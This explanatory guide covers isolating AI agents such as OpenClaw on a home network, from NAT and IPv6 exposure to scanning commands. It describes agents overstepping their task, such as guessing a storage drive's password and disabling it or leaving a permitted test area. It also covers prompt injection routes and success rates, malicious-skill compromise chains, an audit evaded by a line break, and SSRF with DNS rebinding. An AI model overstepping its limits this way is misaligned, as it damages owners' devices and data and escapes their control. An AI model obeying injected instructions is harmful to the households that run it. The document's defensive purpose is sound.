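# AI agents on a home network: what they can reach and how to isolate them

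## Home networks and AI agents: the basics

A home network connects a household's computers, phones and appliances to one another and, through a router, to the internet. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a file editor. When those tools run on a home computer, every connection they open starts inside the home network, on the same side of the router as devices such as laptops, backup drives and cameras. Most home networks have few barriers between their devices, so what an agent can contact depends more on how the household has set up its network than on which language model the agent uses.

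### The router and the example home

The local network consists of all the devices that reach each other through the home router, by cable or Wi-Fi, without crossing the internet. The router gives each device an address when it joins and forwards packets, which are small blocks of data, between the home and the internet. It also translates between the devices' addresses and the one public address from the internet provider, so the whole household can share that public address. The router usually provides the Wi-Fi and a few cable sockets as well, so traffic between two devices in the home often passes through it.

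An example home has nine devices on the network 192.168.1.0/24. An IPv4 address (the older and still common kind) has 32 bits, written as four numbers. The "/24" means that the first 24 bits, written as 192.168.1, are the same for every device in the home, so only the last number differs.

| Device | Address | What it typically offers to other devices |
|---|---|---|
| Router | 192.168.1.1 | Settings page |
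| Laptop | 192.168.1.10 | File sharing or remote login, if switched on |
| Phone | 192.168.1.11 | Usually little; sometimes wireless sync |
| Storage drive | 192.168.1.20 | Shared folders, settings page |
| Printer | 192.168.1.30 | Printing, settings page |
| Camera | 192.168.1.40 | Video, login page |
| Television | 192.168.1.41 | Casting from phones and laptops |
| Smart-home hub | 192.168.1.50 | Control of lights, locks and sensors |
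| Mini PC with the agent | 192.168.1.60 | Depends on the agent's settings |

The mini PC is the agent's machine, meaning the computer on which the agent's tools run.

### Private addresses, ports and loopback

All nine are private addresses, which work only inside local networks. Rekhter, Moskowitz and colleagues (1996), in *Address Allocation for Private Internets*, list the three ranges set aside for this purpose:

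- 10.0.0.0 to 10.255.255.255
- 172.16.0.0 to 172.31.255.255
- 192.168.0.0 to 192.168.255.255

Anyone may use private IP addresses without asking permission, so many homes have a device at 192.168.1.20. That address identifies a particular storage drive only to devices on the same network. Private addresses were set aside to save scarce public addresses and keep routing manageable. "Address Allocation for Private Internets", by Rekhter and colleagues, does not cover security and assumes that a device with a private address can communicate with every other device inside the network.

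An address identifies a device, and a port number, from 0 to 65535, identifies a particular program on it. A program that waits for connections on a port provides a service. By convention, common services use fixed ports: 80 for unencrypted web pages, 443 for encrypted ones, 22 for remote login by SSH, 445 for Windows-style file sharing, and 631 for printing. "192.168.1.20, port 445" therefore means the file-sharing service on the storage drive. Anyone who can reach an open port can try to get into the service behind it, though the port is not a weakness in itself, since the service may require a password.

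A computer uses the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, to connect to itself, and packets sent to that address never leave the machine. A service that listens only on loopback accepts connections only from programs on the same computer. If the mini PC runs a service this way, the agent's tools can connect to it because they also run on the mini PC, but the camera cannot.

### Two packets from the agent's machine

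When the agent needs a file from the storage drive, the mini PC compares the drive's address, 192.168.1.20, with its own network. The first three numbers match, so the drive must be local. The mini PC broadcasts a query to the whole network for the drive's hardware address, the drive replies, and the mini PC sends its packet to that hardware address. If both machines plug into the router, the router passes the packet from one socket to another without translating its addresses, and its firewall ordinarily does not inspect the packet. The drive receives a connection from the mini PC's address, 192.168.1.60, and answers it directly.

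Suppose the agent opens a website at 198.51.100.7, and the home's public address is 203.0.113.25 (both addresses are reserved for examples). The first three numbers of the website's address do not match those of the mini PC's private address, so the mini PC sends the packet to the router. The router replaces the private source address with the public one, picks a new port number, records the pairing in a table and sends the packet on. When the reply arrives, the router finds the pairing in its table and reverses the change.

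| Step | Source address and port | Destination address and port |
|---|---|---|
| Mini PC to router | 192.168.1.60, port 51000 | 198.51.100.7, port 443 |
| Router to website | 203.0.113.25, port 40001 | 198.51.100.7, port 443 |
| Website to router | 198.51.100.7, port 443 | 203.0.113.25, port 40001 |
| Router to mini PC | 198.51.100.7, port 443 | 192.168.1.60, port 51000 |

Network address translation (NAT) lets many private addresses share one public address. The packet header that reaches the website does not contain the private address 192.168.1.60.

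### What address translation blocks

A home router blocks most uninvited connections even if its owner has never opened the settings page. Suppose someone on the internet tries to reach the household's files by sending a packet to its public address, 203.0.113.25, on port 445. The router's table has no entry for that port to show which of the nine devices should get the packet, so the router doesn't forward it. The sender can't address the packet to 192.168.1.20 instead, because internet providers are not supposed to forward packets addressed to private ranges.

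Address translation protects home devices only as a side effect. Van de Velde, Hain and colleagues (2007), in *Local Network Protection for IPv6*, attribute the protection to the lack of a table entry for unsolicited incoming traffic, not to the rewriting of addresses. They give the example of a router with a permanent rule that forwards traffic on every port to one machine. That machine runs the same risk as it would without translation. Households create smaller versions of this rule when they set up port forwarding, for instance to watch a camera from the office. According to Rye, Levin and Beverly (2025), in *Where Have All the Firewalls Gone?*, webcams commonly have such rules. These webcams and the routers themselves have been almost the only home targets within reach of botnets, the networks of hijacked devices that scan the internet for more devices to hijack.

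Address translation also doesn't protect against connections that begin inside the network. Once the mini PC has contacted a website, the router lets the replies in, whatever they contain. Van de Velde and colleagues identified trojan horses, harmful programs that a user installs in the belief that they are useful, as a routine way past NAT. An agent gives an attacker another way in, since it may open outbound connections all day and act on the replies. Those replies can contain hidden instructions that the agent then follows, an attack called prompt injection. If the instructions cause the mini PC to connect to the storage drive, the packets take the direct local path described above and never reach the translation table.

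IPv6, the newer addressing system, removes even the accidental protection. It has so many addresses that the provider can give each home a block of public ones, and a printer can have an address that the rest of the internet can contact. The home then needs a real firewall. Under a draft from the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, the firewall in a home router should let outside traffic in only where a device inside has opened a path for it, with exceptions that the owner sets by hand.

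Many routers do not apply it. Rye and colleagues sent probes to ten easily guessed addresses in each of about 2.25 billion blocks of home IPv6 addresses and got replies from 14.9 million addresses that they classed as internal. That figure overstates the number of exposed appliances, because many of the replies came from the inward-facing side of the router. The printer count is better evidence of exposure. The scan found 45,129 distinct HP printers, while the search engine Shodan listed 4,130 for the entire IPv4 internet after the researchers removed decoys and duplicates. In the example home, this means checking IPv4 and IPv6 access separately. Most devices there will have IPv6 addresses as well as the ones in the table, and a rule that blocks 192.168.1.20 does not block the same drive's IPv6 address.

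### Inside the home: the flat network and device discovery

The example home is a flat network, a local network on which every device can contact every other. Help Net Security's *Firewalla outlines a zero trust approach to fixing flat home networks* describes most home networks as growing this way as the household adds phones and appliances. The description comes from an announcement by Firewalla, which sells equipment for dividing networks and so has a commercial interest in describing them this way, but it is a fair account of what an ordinary router does by default. A flat network is also useful, because the laptop has to reach the printer and the phone has to reach the television.

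Decades of NAT seem to have led device makers to assume that connections come from inside the home network. In the IPv6 scan, 18.7% of the internal addresses that answered a ping also answered on at least one of the service ports tested, compared with 4.7% of the external, internet-facing ones. Rye and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that devices inside the home tacitly treat any connection as coming from the same network, whereas router makers learned long ago to restrict access from outside. This is a guess about the makers' reasoning, but it fits the numbers. If it is right, a program on the mini PC gets the access that manufacturers intended for trusted members of the household.

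Such a program does not need to know the addresses in advance. In device discovery, devices broadcast their presence on the local network, so a phone can list nearby televisions without anyone typing an address. Two common protocols for this are mDNS and SSDP. Girish, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied this traffic in a test home with 93 smart devices in *In the Room Where It Happens*. Girish told network operators in Prague that 93% of the devices used protocols that broadcast to the whole network, and 73% used multicast protocols, including mDNS and SSDP, which address a group of devices at once. Some of this traffic is routine, such as the hardware-address query that the mini PC sent before contacting the drive. The discovery messages reveal more, because they contain unencrypted device names (which may include the owner's first name and the room), hardware addresses and permanent identifiers.

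Ordinary software already collects this information. Girish described an advertising and anti-cheat library inside Android apps that queried every address from 192.168.0.0 to 192.168.0.255 and sent what it learned about the local network to a server on the internet. The apps needed only the standard internet permission, which Android grants at installation without asking the user. A shell on the mini PC can do the same with one short command.

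### Where an agent's connections come from

The model behind an agent often runs in a data centre, but the agent's connections to devices in the home come from somewhere else, because a language model only produces output and another program has to act on it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, says that the model never runs anything itself. If the owner of the example home asks the agent to find last year's tax return on the storage drive, the model can only output a request to search the drive, and another program has to run the search.

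1. The agent program on the mini PC sends the request to the model, along with a description of the tools available.
2. The model returns a structured request to use one of them: run a command that lists a folder on 192.168.1.20.
3. The agent program runs the command on the mini PC. The packets to the drive leave from 192.168.1.60.
4. The agent program sends the list of files back to the model, which either requests another tool or writes its answer.

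The data centre exchanges packets only with the mini PC, over a connection that the mini PC opened, so NAT does not block the traffic. The storage drive receives an ordinary local connection from the mini PC. Its addresses and ports do not show whether the owner typed the command or a remote model generated it.

Some tools run in the data centre. Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval and one form of code execution on its own servers, while the developer's application has to run the shell, file-editing, desktop and browser tools. OpenAI's *Shell* documentation lets developers choose where commands run, either in a container that OpenAI hosts, which has no outbound network access by default, or in a shell on their own machine. A container is a set of processes kept apart from the rest of a computer while sharing its operating-system kernel. If the agent tries to open 192.168.1.1, a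 browser on the mini PC reaches the login page of the household's router, but a retrieval tool in a data centre can't, because from there the same address leads to some other machine or to none. One agent may have tools of both kinds, so an owner has to check where each of them runs.

The agents that people install at home are mostly local tools, and OpenClaw is a well-known example. *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data*, from the research firm Forrester, describes it as a self-hosted assistant that takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, forwards them to a large language model, and can access files, run commands and use a browser. It works best on a computer that is always on, and many enthusiasts have bought a Mac mini to run it, so the example home includes a mini PC.

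Running the model at home as well would keep the owner's queries away from the model provider. It would not change what the agent can contact, because the tools would still run at 192.168.1.60. Few owners seem to do this so far. In *Personal AI, On Personal Devices*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026) observe that OpenClaw and similar agents send nearly every query to models in the cloud. When they replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with a small model that can run on a personal computer, without changing the rest of the agent, accuracy fell by 25 to 39 percentage points on tests of everyday assistant tasks. They recovered much of the lost accuracy by redesigning the software around the model, so local models may become more common.

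Wherever the model runs, an owner who wants to keep the agent away from the storage drive has to block the path between .60 and .20. The owner can do this on the mini PC, for instance by confining the agent to a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), or on the network, by moving the mini PC to a guest network or a VLAN. Guest networks and VLANs are ways to run separate networks over the same equipment.

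## Decide what you are protecting against

An agent on the mini PC can act against its owner in four ways. It may follow instructions hidden in something it reads, run a harmful add-on, take commands from a stranger who reaches the port or chat account the owner uses to control it, or overstep its task without any attack. Moving the mini PC to a separate network limits the damage in each case because the agent can no longer reach the storage drive and the other devices. A separate network does not protect the email account, saved passwords and documents that the owner has already given the agent, so a household has to decide which losses it cares about before it picks a barrier.

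### Prompt injection

Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. The agent program adds each tool result to the same list of messages that holds the owner's request, and the model generates its next step from the whole list. Suppose the owner asks for a comparison of new printers, and one of the web pages contains an invisible instruction to find the tax folder on the storage drive and upload it. The model receives that instruction together with the prices. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents and found that all four mix trusted and untrusted text in this way.

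Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can prevent that by sending the command and the data separately. McKerchar, head of security at the security company Sophos, knows of no equivalent fix for language models and considers it unclear whether there can be one (*The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*).

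An attacker only has to place text where the agent will read it, provided the agent has tools that can do harm. They don't need a flaw in the router or even to know that the household exists. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) describes two everyday routes for such text: web research and the owner's chat messages, if the agent reads them. A forwarded "Good morning" greeting can carry the attack. Microsoft adds a third route, feeds that many agents check on a schedule, where one malicious post can reach all of them.

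Once the injection works, the agent can do whatever its tools and logins allow, such as running a command, sending an email or connecting to another device. It may not act immediately. OpenClaw keeps a memory across conversations, and Palo Alto Networks warns that instructions from a message can still be in the agent's context a week later. An attacker could also split an instruction into several pieces that look harmless and only work together. An owner who notices odd behavior may therefore find nothing suspicious in what the agent read that day.

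The owner may also not notice an attack. For most attacks, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counted success only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of the attack. In one scenario, the user asks for urgent emails, and a spoofed marketing message causes the agent to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary that looks normal.

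### How often prompt injection succeeds

Published attack success rates run from 0% to 99%, mainly because the tests measure different things. Some report the share of individual attempts that work, while others report the share of scenarios in which at least one of many attempts works. The second measure is harsher and more useful for an agent that reads strangers' text all day.

Dziemian and colleagues measured how often individual attacks succeeded in a public competition. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from late 2025, in 41 scenarios that included home automation. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, the researchers treat the results as an upper bound on what a single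 attack can do, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen.

A low success rate for known attacks may not predict how well an agent will resist a persistent attacker. Reflection, a company that releases downloadable models, tested eleven downloadable models for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Each model received the same fixed message, which was written as if it came from the user and asked the agent to complete the attacker's goal first. The attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 45.4% across two sets of simulated tasks.

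In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) instead let the attacker learn from earlier tries. They built 100 scenarios in which a model has tools from two unrelated fields. In one, the user books a tutoring session, and the attacker uses text in the booking tool's reply to try to make the model record a set of blood-pressure readings. Sixteen attacking agents, all running Gemini 4 Argon, worked on each scenario. They received a score after every try, shared notes, and had up to 320 tries between them. The attacks succeeded nearly every time against three of the models that had almost completely resisted Reflection's fixed message.

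| Model | Fixed message: share of runs in which it worked (two task sets) | Adaptive attacker: share of scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% and 0.0% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% and 0.0% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% and 0.2% | 99% |

The two columns come from different tasks, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of adaptation alone. Kurakin and colleagues also chose harmless actions as the attacker's goals, because they were testing whether a model sticks to the user's request, not whether it recognises danger. A model that records unwanted blood-pressure readings might still refuse to upload a tax folder. An attacker who hides text in a web page gets no score back from a stranger's mini PC, but can practise on their own copy of the agent.

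Three of the four Google models in the same test did better, but none resisted every attack. The fourth, Gemini 3.6 Flash, failed in 99% of scenarios, as often as the models in the table. With the defences outside the model switched off, the attacker succeeded in 34% of scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon and 90% against the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash. Stronger attackers were more successful. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios for the first 150 tries when weaker Gemini models ran the attack, but in only 87 when Argon ran it. A model that looks safe this year may therefore do worse once attackers have better models, even if the model itself doesn't change.

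The most encouraging figures are for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against the model in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic produced the browser result itself, and it applies to the model running in Anthropic's software. An owner who connects Opus 5 to OpenClaw still gets the benefit of the model's training but may not have the safeguards that Anthropic's software adds.

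The type of tool matters too. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding setting. When it worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, eight would have been enough to reach about 79%, since 1 − (1 − 0.178)^8 ≈ 0.79. Attacks evidently take far more attempts in some scenarios than in others.

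These numbers can't be used to rank models because the developers don't publish comparable ones. VentureBeat compared four developers and found that Anthropic reported results for four kinds of tool and for repeated attempts on some of them, OpenAI gave a single score for one kind, and Google had published no injection test for Gemini 3. *INFUSE* (2026) gives a rough middle value from running many models through the same tasks without defences. A language model acting as judge rated 19.6% of the attacked runs as compromised, while a simpler automatic check found 15.4%.

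A resistant model helps, and so does a rule in the agent's instructions that text from tools is data and never a command. When Reflection added such a rule, the success rate of its fixed attack message against the weakest model fell from 43.4% to 1.1% on one task set and from 45.4% to 4.6% on the other. The *Beam Model Technical Report* does not claim that the rule would stop an attacker who adapts to it. A household should plan for an injection to succeed eventually and limit what the agent can do when that happens.

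### Malicious skills

A skill is an add-on that gives the agent new instructions, and it can include its own programs. Pirch and colleagues count more than a million skills on online marketplaces and note that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones in February 2026. According to McKerchar, some malicious skills already in circulation installed programs that steal passwords, and others opened a connection that let the attacker run commands on the victim's machine.

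This attack requires somebody to install the skill, and that can be the agent itself. Microsoft set out how the rest could go in a five-step scenario in February 2026. Applied to the example home, with an invented skill that sorts scanned receipts, it runs as follows:

1. The attacker publishes the skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, and promotes it in community channels.
2. The owner installs it, or the agent does so because the skill seems to fit a task. Some setups let the agent install skills without asking.
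3. The skill reads what the agent has stored on the mini PC: settings, past conversations, saved passwords and tokens, which are strings that prove to an online service that someone has already logged in. It may also change the files that hold the agent's standing instructions.
4. The attacker uses a token to read and send the owner's email through the provider's normal interface. The activity looks much like the agent's usual work.
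5. The attacker leaves behind a scheduled task or a new account permission, and so keeps control without installing conventional malware.

Microsoft calls this "a plausible compromise chain". The scenario is hypothetical, though the malicious skills in its first step exist. None of the five steps touches another device, so in the example home, the attacker could take over the owner's email even if the storage drive and the camera were on a separate network.

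Laboratory tests support parts of the chain. Pirch and colleagues installed OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw in separate virtual machines, mostly with the recommended default settings. They monitored each operating system's activity instead of relying on the agent's own account. On OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, a malicious skill could download more code and run it immediately, and could write directly to the agent's memory. Neither test applied to IronClaw, which has fewer features.

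Checking skills before installation offers limited protection. OpenClaw's built-in audit looked for a risky programming command but recognised it only when the command and its opening bracket were on the same line, so a line break between them was enough to avoid detection. A skill can also be harmless when the owner reads it and fetch its harmful part later. An owner who can't read code is better off installing very few skills and assuming that each one has full access to the mini PC.

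### A stranger at the control interface

OpenClaw takes orders through chat apps and a web page on the machine where it runs. A stranger who gets access to either can give the agent orders directly, without hiding them in a document, and it will handle them as it would the owner's. They can ask it to list the files, read the mail or install a skill.

McKerchar cites research that found more than 30,000 OpenClaw installations exposed on the internet. The example home's router normally blocks outside connections to the mini PC, unless the owner has forwarded a port to it or it is reachable over IPv6. The router doesn't protect the mini PC from a hijacked television on the same flat network, and some web pages can reach the interface through the owner's browser. Blocking these two routes takes separate steps.

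### An agent that exceeds its task

An agent can also do damage with no attacker involved. Suppose the owner asks it to make the printer save scans to the storage drive, and the drive rejects the login. The agent might report the problem, or it might try common passwords on the drive's settings page, get in, and turn off the password requirement so that scanning works. The owner asked for a result but set no limits on how to get it. This can happen whenever an agent meets an obstacle and has tools powerful enough to get around it.

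Gray Swan measured this tendency in Reflection's Beam model, using tasks that the model could finish either honestly or by crossing a declared line. In one task, a capture-the-flag exercise, Beam had to break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. When it could find the text within the permitted area, it stayed there in all five runs. When the only solution lay outside, it left the permitted area in four of five. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, when a weak administrator password opened a shortcut that harmed third parties, Beam took it in three of five runs, which is uncomfortably close to the storage-drive example.

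These figures do not give a rate for households. Five runs is a small sample, Gray Swan designed the tasks to include a temptation, and a capture-the-flag exercise requires the model to break into something, which nobody asks a home agent to do. But the test specified where the permitted area ended, and households rarely tell their agents this.

The difference between none of five and four of five matters when isolating an agent because isolation creates obstacles. If the owner cuts the mini PC off from the storage drive and then asks for a file on it, the agent is like a player who can't win inside the permitted area: it can't complete the task without getting around the block. It would be sensible to give the agent tasks that fit its access and to tell it to stop and ask when something blocks it. The barrier should also be somewhere the agent can't change it, such as on the router, with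 a password that isn't stored on the mini PC.

Stronger models could make this cause more serious. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company says it strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by the model, whether they come from misuse or from misalignment, in which the model pursues something its developers didn't intend. Even a much less capable home agent could get into a camera that still has its factory password.

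### What network isolation can and cannot protect

Network isolation protects things that an attacker can reach only by sending packets across the local network. In the example home, these are the shared folders on the storage drive, the camera's video, the router's settings page and any service open on the laptop. If the mini PC can't connect to the storage drive at 192.168.1.20, a hijacked agent can't delete the backups or use the drive to reach other devices.

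Anything already on the mini PC, or reachable with a login stored there, gets no such protection. For OpenClaw, that can be nearly everything. Palo Alto Networks says that to work as designed, OpenClaw needs access to passwords, the keys that programs use to log in to online services, browser history, cookies and all files on the system. When a hijacked agent sends the owner's mail to a stranger, the packets travel from the mini PC to the mail provider, as they do for ordinary email, so a rule about the storage drive doesn't affect them.

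Putting the agent on a separate network does not fully protect some home devices. Many cameras and smart-home hubs take commands through their manufacturer's servers as well as over the local network. An agent with a token for that service can unlock the front door from a separate network, because the command reaches the hub over the internet. Similarly, an agent that can delete documents in the owner's cloud storage can remove them from a synchronised folder on the laptop without contacting the laptop.

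To protect accounts and data, the owner has to change what the agent holds. A helpful test is the "lethal trifecta", a term from the software developer Simon Willison that Palo Alto Networks and McKerchar also use for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. An attacker needs all three to steal data through prompt injection. An agent that researches printers on the open web but has no private files can waste the owner's money or attack other devices, but it has little to leak. An agent that sorts tax documents is much safer if it never opens a web page or reads incoming mail.

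### Does separation help if a stranger can command the agent?

McKerchar argues that anyone who can message an agent in effect receives the agent's permissions, even on a segmented network (one divided into separate parts). His example is an email that asks the agent to reply with the contents of the owner's password manager. If the agent has access to the password manager and obeys the email, no barrier between the mini PC and the camera would stop it.

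The argument is correct about accounts, so a separate network isn't the whole solution. Separation still helps, because the stranger who sends the email gets only the agent's permissions. If the mini PC can't reach the storage drive, the stranger can't reach it through the agent.

Pirch and colleagues came close to testing this reply directly. NemoClaw runs an unmodified OpenClaw inside a container that restricts its file access and filters its network connections, so comparing the two shows how the same agent fares with and without a boundary. The attacker was an ordinary chat contact with permission to message the agent. All five attempts to reach protected parts of the machine succeeded against plain OpenClaw, including one that collected stored passwords. Only one of the five succeeded against NemoClaw, and it revealed the agent's basic instructions. NemoClaw was also the only one of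 the four agents that refused to fetch an arbitrary web address for the contact.

The same contact could still read other users' conversations with NemoClaw and make it send messages to outsiders, because the container restricted neither. That boundary was inside one computer, but the same principle applies to a boundary between two home networks. Each restricts what it covers no matter who is instructing the agent, and an attacker can still use whatever it doesn't cover.

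McKerchar recommends running OpenClaw only in a disposable sandbox, a closed-off environment that the owner can delete and rebuild, with no access to sensitive data. The sandbox acts as a barrier, and keeping sensitive data out of it leaves little to steal. He also doubts that even experienced organisations can make OpenClaw safe while keeping it useful. Households face the same trade-off, since an agent without access to the owner's email can't answer it. The owner of the example home might reasonably accept some risk to a secondary email account but none to the family's backups.

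| Cause | Assets most at risk | Controls that help |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Email, tokens and files that the agent can use; other devices if the network is flat | Separate accounts with few permissions; approval before the agent sends or deletes anything; a separate network; limits on outbound connections |
| Malicious skill | Everything stored on the agent's machine, including its standing instructions; other devices if the network is flat | Few skills, and none without the owner's approval; a virtual machine or dedicated computer that the owner can rebuild; a separate network |
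| Stranger at the control interface | Everything the owner can order the agent to do | An interface closed to other devices and web pages; a short list of people who may message the agent |
| Agent exceeding its task | Devices with weak passwords; files and settings that the agent can change | A separate network with rules the agent can't edit; read-only access; backups out of its reach; tasks that fit its access |

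## List what the agent can reach and how a compromise could spread

Before choosing a barrier, the owner of the example home needs an inventory of what the agent can reach without one. The inventory records which devices and services respond to the mini PC, what login protects each, and whether the mini PC already has that login. The last item is easy to forget, but a strong password on the storage drive does not keep out the agent if the mini PC has that password saved.

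### Take the inventory from the agent's machine

Most routers have a settings page that lists each connected device's name, IP address and hardware address. This list is a good place to start because it includes devices that nobody remembers installing. Bitdefender (2026), which sells security software for home routers, counted an average of 24 connected devices per home, so the example home, with nine, has relatively few. To identify an unfamiliar entry, the owner can unplug devices one at a time until it disappears, though some routers take several minutes to update the list.

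The router's list doesn't show which ports are open, and it may omit devices with manually set addresses, so the rest of the inventory has to run on the mini PC. The commands below are for Linux and use Nmap, a free program that checks which devices and ports respond on a network. "eth0" is a placeholder for the name of the mini PC's network card, which the first command shows.

| Command | What it shows |
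|---|---|
| `ip addr` | The mini PC's own IPv4 and IPv6 addresses |
| `ip route show table all` | The networks it can send packets to, including most VPNs |
| `nmap -sn 192.168.1.0/24` | Which of the 256 local IPv4 addresses answer |
| `nmap -Pn -p- 192.168.1.20` | Which TCP ports on the storage drive answer |
| `ping -6 -c 3 ff02::1%eth0`, then `ip -6 neigh` | IPv6 addresses of devices nearby |
| `nmap -6 -Pn -p- ADDRESS` | The same port check over IPv6 |
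| `sudo ss -tlnp` | Services on the mini PC that are waiting for connections |

Nmap labels a port "open" if a service accepts the connection, "closed" if the device replies that nothing is listening there, and "filtered" if a firewall seems to have dropped the packet. A closed port has no service to attack, but the reply shows that packets from the mini PC reach the device. If someone later turns on file sharing on the laptop, the agent will be able to reach it.

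IPv6 needs a different method because a typical home network has 2^64 addresses, too many to try one by one. At a million tries per second, a full sweep would take more than 500,000 years. The `ping` command in the table contacts all nearby devices at once, and `ip -6 neigh` lists those that the mini PC has heard from. Some devices ignore the ping, so comparing the result with any IPv6 addresses in the router's list can reveal devices it missed. An address that begins with fe80 works only with the network card's name after it, as in the `ping` command.

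These port checks cover TCP, the protocol behind file sharing, remote login and most web pages. Device discovery and some other services use UDP, a simpler protocol. Nmap can also check UDP (`sudo nmap -sU`), but more slowly and less reliably. The owner should scan only the household's own networks. Scanning an employer's network through a VPN may trigger a security alert.

For each open port, the owner then tries to get in as a stranger would, with a private browser window for web pages and a guest login for shared folders. Suppose the example home produces these results:

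| Target | What answers the mini PC | Login | What access would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Settings page | Owner's password, also used on the camera | Changing firewall rules, opening ports, redirecting web traffic |
| Laptop and phone | Nothing | None needed | Nothing at present |
| Storage drive | Shared folders, settings page | Password saved on the mini PC | Reading, changing or deleting files and backups |
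| Printer | Printing, settings page | No password | Printing, changing where scans go |
| Camera | Video, login page | Same password as the router | Watching the video, changing settings |
| Television | Casting | No password | Playing content on the screen |
| Smart-home hub | Control service | Token saved on the mini PC | Operating lights and locks |
| Mini PC itself | Photo database, on loopback only | No password | Reading or deleting the photo records |
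| Parents' home, through a VPN | Their router's settings page | Factory password | Changing their router |

The router matters most because it will enforce many of the isolation rules, and anyone who can log in to it from the mini PC can remove them. The printer may matter more than it seems to, because if it saves scans to the storage drive, it has its own login for the drive.

In the list of services on the mini PC, 127.0.0.1 marks a service that listens only on loopback, while 0.0.0.0 or [::] means that other devices can connect too. Programmers often leave loopback services without a password on the assumption that only the owner's programs can connect, and the agent is one of the owner's programs. (Connections from other devices into the agent need separate measures.)

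A VPN, which is an encrypted link to another network, can let the agent reach devices outside the house. In the example, the owner set one up to keep a second backup at their parents' home, so a hijacked agent can also contact the parents' devices. If the VPN runs on the router instead of the mini PC, the remote network won't appear in the mini PC's list of routes, so the owner also has to check the router's VPN page.

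### What each tool can contact

The scan shows what the mini PC can reach, and an agent without a shell may be able to use only part of that.

| Tool running on the mini PC | What it can contact at home |
|---|---|
| Shell, or a skill that runs its own code | Every address and port that the mini PC can reach |
| Browser | Web pages on any device, including settings pages, with any logins saved in the browser |
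| Web-fetch tool | Mostly pages that open without a login |
| File editor | Any shared folder connected to the mini PC |
| Smart-home connector | Whatever the hub controls |

An agent can delete the family's backups with just a file editor if the mini PC shows the storage drive's shared folder as a local folder. When the editor changes a file there, the operating system sends the change over the network to the drive.

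Removing a tool helps only if no other tool offers the same access. If an owner blocks the storage drive in the browser's settings but leaves the agent a shell, the agent can still try to reach the drive through the shell. Pirch and colleagues warn that an attacker can get around a restricted channel by using another. Of the four agents they examined, OpenClaw and Nanobot had no network filtering, IronClaw limited some tools to a list of permitted web addresses, and only NemoClaw filtered the agent's connections as a whole.

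### Why a web-fetch tool can open internal addresses

A web-fetch tool downloads the page at an address the model supplies and returns its text. It can do less than a shell, but if it runs on the mini PC, it can open the printer's settings page at 192.168.1.30 as easily as a public website, and a prompt injection can get the model to supply that address. The printer receives an ordinary request from inside the home and answers it. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery (SSRF). An outsider who can't reach an internal address gets a program inside the network to make the request. The name comes from web servers, where the problem first became familiar.

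The attacker mostly gains information this way, such as device names or a page of settings. Some poorly designed devices also change a setting or restart when a program just opens a particular page.

A harmless test can show whether the tool runs at home:

1. On the laptop, put a text file containing a random word in an otherwise empty folder.
2. Run `python3 -m http.server 8000` in that folder, which makes the file available to other devices.
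3. Open the file from the mini PC's own browser, at 192.168.1.10 on port 8000, to make sure the laptop's firewall allows it.
4. Ask the agent to fetch the file with its web-fetch tool and report the word.
5. Check the agent's log to see which tool it used, then stop the program on the laptop.

If the agent reports the right word, the tool runs at home and doesn't block private addresses. An error could mean that the tool runs in a data centre, or that it runs on the mini PC and blocks private addresses.

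A refusal can be easy to get around, depending on when the tool checks the address. The simplest check looks at the text of the web address and rejects anything that starts with 192.168. But most web addresses contain a name instead of a number, and the Domain Name System (DNS) supplies the number only when a program looks up the name. Anyone who owns a domain can point one of its names to 192.168.1.20. The name doesn't start with 192.168, so the request passes the check and the tool connects to the storage drive.

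The tool therefore has to check the number that DNS returns. Even this fails if the tool looks the name up once for the check and again for the connection. The domain's owner can return a public address the first time and a private one a moment later, a technique called DNS rebinding. A safe tool works in this order:

1. It looks the name up and collects every IPv4 and IPv6 address in the reply.
2. It refuses the request if any of those addresses is on its blocked list.
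3. It connects to one of the addresses it has checked, without a second lookup.
4. It starts again from step 1 whenever a page redirects it, because a public page can redirect to an internal one.

If the tool sends its requests through a proxy, a program that makes connections for other programs, the proxy looks up the name, so it has to do the checking.

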